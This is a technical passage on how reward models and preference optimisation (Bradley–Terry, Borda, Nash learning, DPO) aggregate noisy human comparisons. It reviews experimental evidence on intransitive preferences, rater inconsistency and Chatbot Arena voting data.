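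The Borda count depends on which alternatives the developer includes and how often each is drawn. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5, followed by the first at 4.5. If the third response makes up 2% of the draws, with the rest split equally between the other two, the Borda count ranks the second response highest. If it makes up 4%, the first response ranks highest, and more data would not correct the ranking.

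They also show that the Borda count can favour options that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the other two at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so it has the highest Borda count. The sign estimator would also choose it.

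To see how common such sensitivity might be, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They inferred each political group's utilities from its answers, assuming that the shares of answers follow Luce's choice rule. Changing how often each option appears as an alternative altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136.

*Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the judge is. To address this, it estimates a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. The distribution can help a developer detect hidden context and lets her avoid responses that some people might value very little.

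### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

No method can reliably rank options by average utility from one anonymous comparison per person. The two-group example shows why for the case of two options. A win rate of 52.6% could come from that population, where the option has an average utility of −0.2, or from one where everybody gains 0.10. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem arises for any continuous model of individual choice, not just those with a logistic link.

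Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose as a result. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person who values two responses at u and v chooses the first with probability F(k(u − v)), where k is one over the noise scale. A higher k means steadier judgments. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

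Suppose k = 5 and there are many responses. A minority of about 20% values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response and the majority leans only slightly against it, so overall the special response wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. Since every choice rate is 50%, a method can find the special response only by luck. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, so a wrong guess reduces average utility by a factor of 2.5.

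Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other permitted policy. The proof bounds the logistic curve by straight lines. For any u and v between 0 and 1,

F(k(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ k·u/4 − (F(k) − 1/2)·v

Because the right-hand side is linear, averaging it over people leaves only average utilities. Let N be the average utility of the Nash policy and M that of the best permitted policy. Since the Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best one, 0 ≤ k·N/4 − (F(k) − 1/2)·M, and so

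M/N ≤ k / (4F(k) − 2)

The bound is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.53 for k = 5, and it approaches k/2 as k grows. When people's judgments are steadier, their choices contain less information about how much they care, so more average utility can be lost.

Gölz and colleagues show that when a policy optimizes a pooled reward model and can choose any response, the distortion is at most the square of this bound. For large k, the distortion can be about k, twice the best possible value. If the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. The reward model may fit comparisons with a very common response well at the expense of the responses that the policy can use.

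These bounds describe the worst populations, and a developer who knows something about her users can improve on them. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that can give different responses to different groups of users. From one comparison per person, the policy approaches the same bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

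### Learning more from each person

Shirali and colleagues also study what a developer gains by recording who made each judgment. Two judgments from the same person reveal how much people differ. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, the rate at which people choose A twice is the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p across people. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the training objective. The correction uses the approximation

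E[ F(gap) ] ≈ F(average gap) + ½ F″(average gap) × variance of the gap

This helps when differences are roughly symmetric, but it would not fix the two-group example. F″(0) is zero, so an average gap of 0 still corresponds to a choice rate of 50%, and a rate of 53% still implies a positive average. The variance doesn't indicate which side feels more strongly.

A panel with one member of each type, all judging the same pair, is enough to recover the average gap. The probability that all of them choose A is the product of F(gap) over the panel, and the probability that all choose B is the product of F(−gap). Since F(t)/F(−t) = exp(t), the ratio of the first probability to the second is exp(sum of the gaps). In a panel of ten that matches the two-group example, seven members have a gap of 1 and three have a gap of −3, so the sum is 7 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −2. The panel is therefore about seven times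 as likely to choose B unanimously as to choose A unanimously, which gives the average gap the correct sign.

But such a panel would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons can converge to the right answer only if it discards every case where the panel disagrees. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging them keeps those cases, but requires enough data on each type.

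In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) consider asking people to choose the best of three options rather than the better of two. They assume that utilities vary across the population according to a joint normal distribution, so people who like one response may also tend to like another. Pairwise choices cannot identify these correlations. For instance, if all the average utilities are equal, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are.

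Choices among three options do identify the correlations between utilities. Suppose A, B and C have equal average utilities and equal spreads, and each person likes A and B almost equally, while opinions of C are unrelated. C is then the favourite of nearly half the population, and A and B of about a quarter each. If opinions of all three were unrelated, each would be the favourite of a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such choices determine all the averages and correlations, apart from the zero and unit of the utility scale, which are arbitrary. But because the normal distribution is symmetric, the model assumes that the majority in each pair prefers the option with the higher average utility, so it can't represent the two-group example either.

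### Should the average or the majority decide?

So far, this section has treated average utility as the goal. One argument for this is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. He proved that society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, society is indifferent whenever every individual is, and society treats people alike.

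Shirali and colleagues add that people's choices don't reveal the zero point of their utilities. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities would leave their choices the same but could change who counts as worst off, so a rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off person would depend on an arbitrary constant. Ranking options by average utility avoids this problem, because the 10 raises every option's average equally.

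The unit is harder to defend, because the utilities of 1 and −3 in the two-group example assume that everyone has the same noise scale. The same choices would arise if the majority gained 1, the minority lost only 1, and the minority's judgments had a third as much noise. The average utility would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the majority's choice would be right. Majority rule gives the same answer in both cases, because it counts only which option each person prefers.

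Majority rule also avoids some of the Borda count's dependence on other options. Suppose 60% of people always rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% always rank them B, C, A. A is most people's favourite and beats each rival 60% of the time. But B beats C every time and beats A 40% of the time, so B's Borda count is 70%, compared with 60% for A. If the developer dropped C, A would have the higher Borda count.

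*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train a reward model that follows the majority. The developer replaces all the judgments on a pair of responses with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, which is known as the Copeland rule. Any response that beats all its rivals comes first.

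Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models often have this property already, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. This may help explain why such training works well in practice. But the "majority" for each pair is then a single person. In the two-group example, that person's label would favour the new option 53% of the time and the status quo 47%. The guarantee therefore applies to the recorded labels, not to the population they came from.

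Majority rule doesn't always produce a winner that beats all the other responses, as in the three-group example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Even when there is a winner, a policy that always gives it ignores everyone who disagrees. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if 60% of people prefer one response and 40% another, it would be fairer to give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%.

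## How well do people's comparisons fit these assumptions?

Several experiments on people have rejected the assumption that noise is constant. They are less decisive about whether people rank options on a single scale, because someone whose priorities shift from day to day can appear to have no consistent ranking. A model that assumes constant noise can still predict well, as it does for people's votes between chatbots.

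### Thurstone's measurement of spread

Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) described a way to estimate the spread of each option's noise from choices alone. He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school all 78 pairs of 13 nationalities and ethnic groups and asked which of each pair they would rather associate with. The pupils had to choose even if they were guessing.

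The idea is that a wide spread pulls all of an option's choice rates towards 50%. Let x(A, K) be the number of standard deviations that matches the rate at which A beats a rival K. Thurstone's unit makes the average spread 1. If K's spread is close to that average and A's doesn't differ much from it, then

x(A, K) = (u(A) − u(K)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(K)²) ≈ √2 · (u(A) − u(K)) / (1 + σ(A))

The values of x(A, K) across rivals K therefore vary less when σ(A) is large, and their standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + σ(A)). For the English this standard deviation was 0.43, which implies a spread of 1.31.

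The same reasoning gives a test of constant noise. If all spreads are equal, the x values for the English and those for the Canadians differ only by a constant, so plotting one set against the other, with one point for each rival, gives points on a line with a slope of 1. Thurstone found that the best-fitting lines for his data had other slopes.

With equal spreads, the predicted choice rates missed the observed ones by 3.6 percentage points on average. Separate spreads reduced this to 2.5 points. Chance alone would produce an average miss of about 1.5 points for pairs that split 90 to 10 and 2.5 points for even splits, so it could account for most of the remaining error. The model with separate spreads had 12 more parameters, and Thurstone tested it on the same data he used to fit it. But if the spreads were really equal, the extra parameters would typically have reduced the error by only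 about 10%, and it fell by 30%.

Each pupil judged each pair once, so the spreads may measure disagreement between pupils more than inconsistency in each pupil's own judgements. Thurstone interpreted them this way. He found the largest spread for Jews and concluded that attitudes towards them varied more than attitudes towards any other group.

### What different patterns of choice rule out

Unequal spreads are compatible with every option having a single average utility. Other patterns would be harder to reconcile with a utility scale:

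| Pattern | Example: A over B, B over C, A over C | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of strong stochastic transitivity | 90%, 90%, 85% | One utility per option with constant noise |
| Majority cycle | 67%, 67%, 33% | One utility per option with any noise difference whose median is zero |
| Violation of the triangle inequality for choice rates | 90%, 90%, 70% | Random utilities of any kind, if their distribution doesn't depend on which pair is shown |

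The triangle inequality holds because, at any moment, a person's total utilities put the options in order. If A is above B 90% of the time and B is above C 90% of the time, both are true at once at least 80% of the time, so A is above C at least that often. In general, the rates for A above B and B above C can't add up to more than 1 plus the rate for A above C.

A majority cycle can arise without breaking the triangle inequality. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), describe a professor who meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to the classroom she has just taught in. On Mondays her ranking is A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the week, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle even though her ranking is consistent on each day. No fixed utilities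 with median-zero noise can describe her, but a random-utility model with skewed noise can.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce majority cycles. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a section of a disc. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, ignoring the small difference in probability, but to choose the better chance between the two extreme gambles, where they would notice the large difference.

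He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. The first participant preferred each gamble to the next one in the series between 75% and 85% of the time, but preferred the first gamble to the last only 15% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require that last percentage to be at least 85%, and a Bradley–Terry model that matched the four neighbouring pairs would predict 99.7%.

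Six of the eight participants had majority cycles, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. One participant said in an interview that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were similar and the higher probability when they were far apart. When told what transitivity meant, the participants were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

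The cycles depended on how much the gambles differed in probability and payoff. In a separate single-session test with 36 students, 13 met the criterion for a cycle with the original gambles. Six did when the differences in probability were larger, and eight did when the differences in payoff were smaller.

### Intransitive preferences or changing ones?

Later statisticians disagreed with Tversky's test. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test assumes that the best-fitting choice rates lie well inside the region the hypothesis allows. When the data violate weak stochastic transitivity, those rates lie on the edge of the region, with some at exactly 50%, so the usual significance levels are wrong. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected for this in 1985 and found only one significant violation. In 2005 a Bayesian analysis by Jay Myung and colleagues favoured Tversky's conclusion, although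 Regenwetter and colleagues object that it didn't consider that people might switch between transitive rankings.

They tested that possibility with the triangle inequality. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it in the raw data, but only one did so significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, again with 20 choices per pair. They used three sets of gambles, including an updated version of Tversky's and one with prizes such as coffees and paperback books. Only one student significantly violated the inequality, on both sets of cash gambles.

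This supports random utility in its broadest sense, in which the noise can have any joint distribution across the options. It doesn't support the single-index model, in which one fixed set of utilities and the same noise for every pair would have to produce the first participant's 15%.

The test can also miss real intransitivity. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but makes the wrong choice a third of the time. She then picks the option she prefers in each pair two-thirds of the time, as the professor does, and satisfies the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect a violation 77% of the time on average. But they based this estimate on 1,000 sets of choice rates drawn at random from all possible sets, and the test may be less likely to detect the milder cycles that Tversky's theory predicts.

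Later experiments have produced stronger evidence of cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox in probability theory, which a simple case illustrates. Let three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

All three pay 5 on average. But A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B pays more than C with probability 5/9, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. Anyone who always chooses the lottery that is more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna report that such cycles can be the most common pattern with their lotteries, even after considering transitive explanations that involve randomness. If so, some people's choices between these lotteries don't come from a utility attached to each one, because what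 they value about a lottery depends on the alternative.

Reviewers also differ in how they read the evidence. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, conclude that people systematically violate standards of consistency ranging from perfect consistency down to weak stochastic transitivity. *Risky decision making* (2016) describes the earlier evidence for intransitivity as inconclusive, because people who switch between transitive preferences and sometimes make mistakes could have produced the same data.

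The dispute is mainly about the weakest standards, and its outcome doesn't affect the evidence against strong stochastic transitivity. In Tversky and Russo's experiment with rectangles, people judged the same difference in area less accurately when the shapes were dissimilar. Since area is a single number, this result counts against constant noise without casting doubt on the scale.

### Do error rates vary with the task?

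Some economists use a simpler model of mistakes, in which a person has a fixed preference between any two gambles and picks the wrong one at the same rate for every pair. Constant noise instead predicts more mistakes when the two gambles' utilities are close.

Tversky's published choice rates can test the simpler model. If a participant always errs at the same rate, the share of choices that go to the preferred gamble should be the same for all ten pairs, apart from chance. One participant chose the same gamble in all 20 trials of one pair but split 11 to 9 on another. A chi-square test rejects a constant error rate at the 5% level for three of the eight participants. With only 20 choices per pair, the test would often miss moderate differences, so the other five participants' results are only weak evidence for the model.

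These results are not evidence against Bradley–Terry, because an 11 to 9 split could mean that the two gambles had similar utilities. To reject constant noise, an experimenter needs either pairs with the same utility gap but different choice rates, as with the rectangles, or choice rates that no set of utility gaps can reproduce.

A model with a constant error rate can also attribute too much to error. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti assumed in 1993 that everyone has transitive preferences and that apparent cycles come from mistakes. They found no support for intransitivity, but Regenwetter and colleagues point out that some of the estimated error rates exceeded 25%. At an error rate of 25%, a person with a transitive ranking of three options would produce a cycle 19% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who tossed a coin for each choice. The person with the transitive ranking would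 also choose differently the second time on 38% of repeated pairs.

The choice of error model can determine which theory of decision-making appears correct. Regenwetter and colleagues cite work by John Hey, Graham Loomes, Robert Sugden and others showing that the same theory of preference can make opposite predictions under different assumptions about error.

Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and González-Vallejo (2009) note that very few models can explain violations of stochastic transitivity, and discuss two that can. In decision field theory, a person's evaluation of the options fluctuates while she deliberates. In the proportional difference model, she compares the options one attribute at a time.

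### How consistently people rate chatbot answers

Judgments about language models are often less stable than judgments about rectangles. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Because these are ratings rather than comparisons, they provide evidence about noise but not about the link function.

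Two scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 out of 683 pairs of scores were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In a robustness check on a much larger set of PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent. If that set matches pairs only by their prompts, it could include scores for different responses to the same question, which a person can have good reason to score differently.

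The clearest cases of inconsistency in PRISM involve identical prompts and responses. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. There were 44 such cases, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had constructed one on the spot. But they selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical material.

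PluriHarms compared people's harm ratings for three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful, and people rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in only 8% of cases. Noise of this size usually preserves the order of two clearly different prompts but makes the size of the difference unreliable.

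Ghafouri and colleagues accept that picking A over B in 75% of contexts can reasonably be treated as a weak preference. They argue that random-utility models don't separate this case from two others, in which the person has no preference or responds to something irrelevant, such as wording or order. A single-index model can represent a missing preference as a utility gap of zero. But if wording shifts people's judgments systematically, a reward model can learn the effect of the wording as if it were part of the utility.

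Repeating questions can't detect when people interpret the same question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the results?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. Raters below the median on this ratio, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than those above it.

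The ratio is an imperfect measure of noise because prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A careful rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a low score and a dangerous one a high score could have a ratio close to 1, as random ratings would. A rater who considers everything about self-harm very harmful would have a low ratio. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from how the ratio is defined.

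The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the paper's details. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These counts add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is how the 18.6% was calculated, removing the less consistent raters flips only about 11% of verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

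Their analysis of who is inconsistent bears more directly on the assumption of constant noise. Age, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The ratio varied much more between themes (estimated variance 0.036) than between people (0.008). If it partly reflects noise, this suggests that the noise scale depends more on the prompt than on the judge. A flexible reward model can absorb that kind of variation by shrinking its utility gaps on noisier prompts, so a good fit would not rule it out.

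### Millions of votes between chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted 30 models to about 1.37 million of these votes on 129 chatbots. Some models kept Bradley–Terry's constant noise. Others gave each chatbot its own spread, as Thurstone did for nationalities, and some of these also allowed the noise to be correlated between chatbots.

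The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of votes for a pair of chatbots, with each tie counted as half a win for each chatbot. The two error columns cover different sets of votes, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Version of Bradley–Terry | Parameters | Error on the fitted votes | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 129 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
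| A separate spread for each chatbot | 258 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Separate spreads and correlations | 645 | 17.4 | 27.1 |

The more flexible models fit the votes they were trained on much better but were hardly any better at predicting new ones. The data are still statistically inconsistent with constant noise. When ties are left out, separate spreads raise the log-likelihood by about 0.0005 per vote, or about 550 over roughly 1.1 million votes. If the votes were independent, 129 useless parameters would raise it by only about 65 by chance. With so many votes, a test can detect a departure from constant noise that is too small to affect predictions.

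The rankings also barely changed from model to model. Kendall's rank correlation between any two of the 30 models was at least 0.96, so their rankings differed in the order of at most 2% of pairs of chatbots. The top of the ranking was stable, and most of the changes were among weaker chatbots.

This success is partly due to the Arena comparing chatbots rather than single answers. Each chatbot's noise averages over many prompts and voters, which probably makes the spreads more alike. Most contests are also fairly close. Without ties, the average log-likelihood is about the same as if every pair split 67 to 33, and in that range different links give nearly the same predictions. All 30 models use logistic noise, so comparing them doesn't test whether normal noise would fit as well. Ameli and colleagues prefer the logistic for its heavier tails and convenience.

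Ties, which make up 20% of the votes, fit the assumptions less well. In a model that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed in 1967, a voter declares a tie when the two total utilities are within a threshold η of each other. With logistic noise,

P(A wins) = F( u(A) − u(B) − η )

and similarly for B, with a tie otherwise. If η is 0.4, equally good chatbots tie 20% of the time, and chatbots separated by a utility gap of 1 tie 16% of the time. Two pairs with the same gap must have the same tie rate.

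The votes don't follow this rule closely. Letting the threshold vary between pairs, with ten extra parameters per chatbot, reduced the error in predicted ties on held-out votes from 67 to 32. With 20 extra parameters per chatbot, the error rose to 66 because the model had started to fit chance variation. The improvement with ten parameters suggests that something besides the utility gap affects how often voters call a tie. For instance, two chatbots that give nearly identical answers might tie more often than two that are equally good in different ways. A forced choice would hide this difference, since votes would split evenly for both pairs.

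## What does training on human feedback take over from these models?

Developers fit a reward model to predict votes, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the sizes of the fitted utility gaps affect how the language model behaves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still describes the Bradley–Terry loss as the most common reward-model objective.

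*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, collect people's comparisons between pairs of its responses, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. The model from the first step serves as the reference policy, where a policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that a separate reward model lets developers train the policy on behaviour that nobody has judged. The reward model scores that behaviour, so any mistaken assumption about the judges' noise also affects those scores.

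### Assumptions about the judges

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They used the Bradley–Terry formula but assumed that people answer 10% of comparisons at random. With F as the logistic function, this gives

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9·F( u(A) − u(B) )

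The reason for the change was that people make some mistakes however large the difference is, whereas the logistic error rate falls towards zero. The change makes training less sensitive to surprising judgments. Suppose the model scores A five points above B and a judge picks B. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly this judgment changes the fitted gap, is 0.99 under the plain logistic link and 0.11 under the modified one. The modified link still assumes constant noise, because the rate of random answers is the same for every pair and judge.

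Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation. This discards the unit that the link function had set, so misjudging the overall noise scale would do little harm. But rescaling all the rewards together can't correct for noise whose scale varies from one situation to another.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry loss for language models from disagreement between annotators. It assumes that each annotator adds a personal bias to the fixed utility of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair.

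### The policy that maximizes a penalized reward

If developers maximized the score alone, the policy could drift towards responses unlike any that people had judged, where the reward model is unreliable. It could also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. For one prompt, the divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π. The goal is to maximize

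average over π of [ r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Writing r as β·log(exp(r/β)) combines the two terms into one logarithm:

−β × average over π of log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it generally doesn't add up to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and define

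π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the policy that maximizes the objective.

For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = ( π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) × exp( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β )

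The exponential here comes from the penalty and involves no assumption about people, whose judgments enter only through r. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the choice rates exactly, exp(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) equals the odds that judges choose A over B. Training therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds by the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, training multiplies a response's odds relative to its rival by 2.7 if it wins 73% of comparisons, and by 99 if it wins 99%.

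The second figure depends heavily on the link. With a normal link instead, scaled to give the same utility gap for a 70% win rate, a 99% win rate would multiply the odds by 43.

A small β magnifies narrow majorities. The option that 70% of people mildly liked and 30% strongly disliked won 53% of comparisons, although its average utility was negative. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the best policy for the fitted reward would multiply the odds of choosing that option over the status quo by 2.8.

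### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), avoids training a separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is therefore the best policy for some reward. This implicit reward is high for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference did. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, but Z(x) is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the utility gap:

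r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β·log( π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β·log( π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) )

So far this is only algebra. The assumption about people enters when Rafailov and colleagues put this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO then adjusts the policy π to minimize the average over all recorded comparisons of

−log F( β·log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β·log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) )

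The logistic link is the function F. The noise scale doesn't appear in the formula because DPO fixes it at 1 for every prompt, pair and judge. If the judges' noise scale were q, the correct loss would divide the gap by q before applying F.

If q were some other constant, DPO with enough data would find the best policy for a penalty of q·β instead of β. The developer could correct this by choosing a different β.

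The utility scale has no fixed zero, but this doesn't affect the policy either. Adding a constant b(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x multiplies both π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), so the factors cancel. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO doesn't restrict which rewards a developer can represent. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each family of rewards that differ only by such constants corresponds to exactly one policy.

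DPO depends on judges being inconsistent. If A beats B every time, the loss keeps falling as the implicit gap grows, so the best-fitting policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. Sun and colleagues credit Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and co-authors with pointing out in 2023 that DPO can overfit in this way. This matters in practice because people usually judge each pair only once, and a single label looks the same as unanimous agreement. The gaps then stay finite because training stops early or because the policy can't fit every pair separately.

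### A single-index model without a known link

Kallus shows how much of this structure remains when the link is unknown. He replaces the fixed penalty with a limit on the average divergence from the reference policy, and assumes this limit is too low for the policy to give only the highest-reward responses. For KL divergence, the best policy π* then has the same exponential form as before, with β equal to a value β* determined by the limit.

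His Proposition 1 says that if the class of policies being trained contains π*, then

P(A over B) = Ψ( log( π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − log( π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

where Ψ(t) = F(β*·t) and F is now the unknown link. The proof uses the same inversion as DPO. The reward equals β* times the policy's log-ratio plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in the gap, and β* becomes part of Ψ, because stretching an unknown link gives another unknown link. Comparisons therefore follow a single-index model in which the index is a difference of policy log-ratios.

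Setting a budget also removes the need to know the unit of utility, because doubling every reward doubles β* and leaves the best policy unchanged. If β were fixed instead, doubling the rewards would make the best policy more extreme.

Kallus points out that the choice rates have the single-index form even if the policy class doesn't contain π*, but then none of the policies the developer is searching among gives the right index. The single-index form does depend on the noise being independent of the prompt and both responses.

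### What a varying noise scale does to the policy

Take again the clear and vague prompts with noise scales of 1 and 2, where one response is better by 1 on both. A flexible reward model fits gaps of 1 and 0.5, and so does DPO's implicit reward. The table shows how much the best policy for the fitted reward multiplies the odds of the better response:

| β | Clear prompt | Vague prompt |
|---|---|---|
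| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 148 |

With the true rewards, the figures for the clear prompt would apply to both prompts. The policy favours the better response on each prompt, but less strongly on the vague one, even though the improvement is worth just as much there. In general, the noise scale q(x) has the same effect as replacing the penalty β with q(x)·β, so the penalty varies by prompt. Adjusting β or setting a budget can't correct this, because each changes the penalty on all prompts by the same factor.

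How much this matters depends on the reference policy. If it gives both responses equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the better response more than 99% of the time on both prompts. If the reference policy instead gives the better response once for every 1,000 times it gives the worse one, the trained policy gives the better response 96% of the time on the clear prompt and 13% on the vague one, an average of 54% if the prompts are equally common. With the same average divergence from the reference, a policy that treated both prompts alike would give the better response 60% of the time.

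Optimization is weaker where judges are less reliable, and this effect persists even with unlimited data. That makes it hard to defend as caution, since a developer who is cautious because her estimates are uncertain should become less cautious as she collects more judgments.

When the noise varies between responses to the same prompt, training can favour the worse response. In the earlier example, a Bradley–Terry fit ranked the experimental poem, C, above the better response, B. With β = 0.1, the resulting policy would roughly triple the odds of C against B.

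### What Bradley–Terry training recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fit converges to when no set of scores can reproduce the choice rates. Let p be the true rate at which A beats B and s the rate that the model predicts. The expected loss on this pair is

−p·log s − (1 − p)·log(1 − s)

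This equals the KL divergence between the true and predicted rates,

p·log(p/s) + (1 − p)·log( (1 − p)/(1 − s) )

plus a term that depends only on p. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted rates are closest to the true ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it.

These weights can determine the ranking. In the poem example, the fit would rank B above C if judges compared B with C at least 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs.

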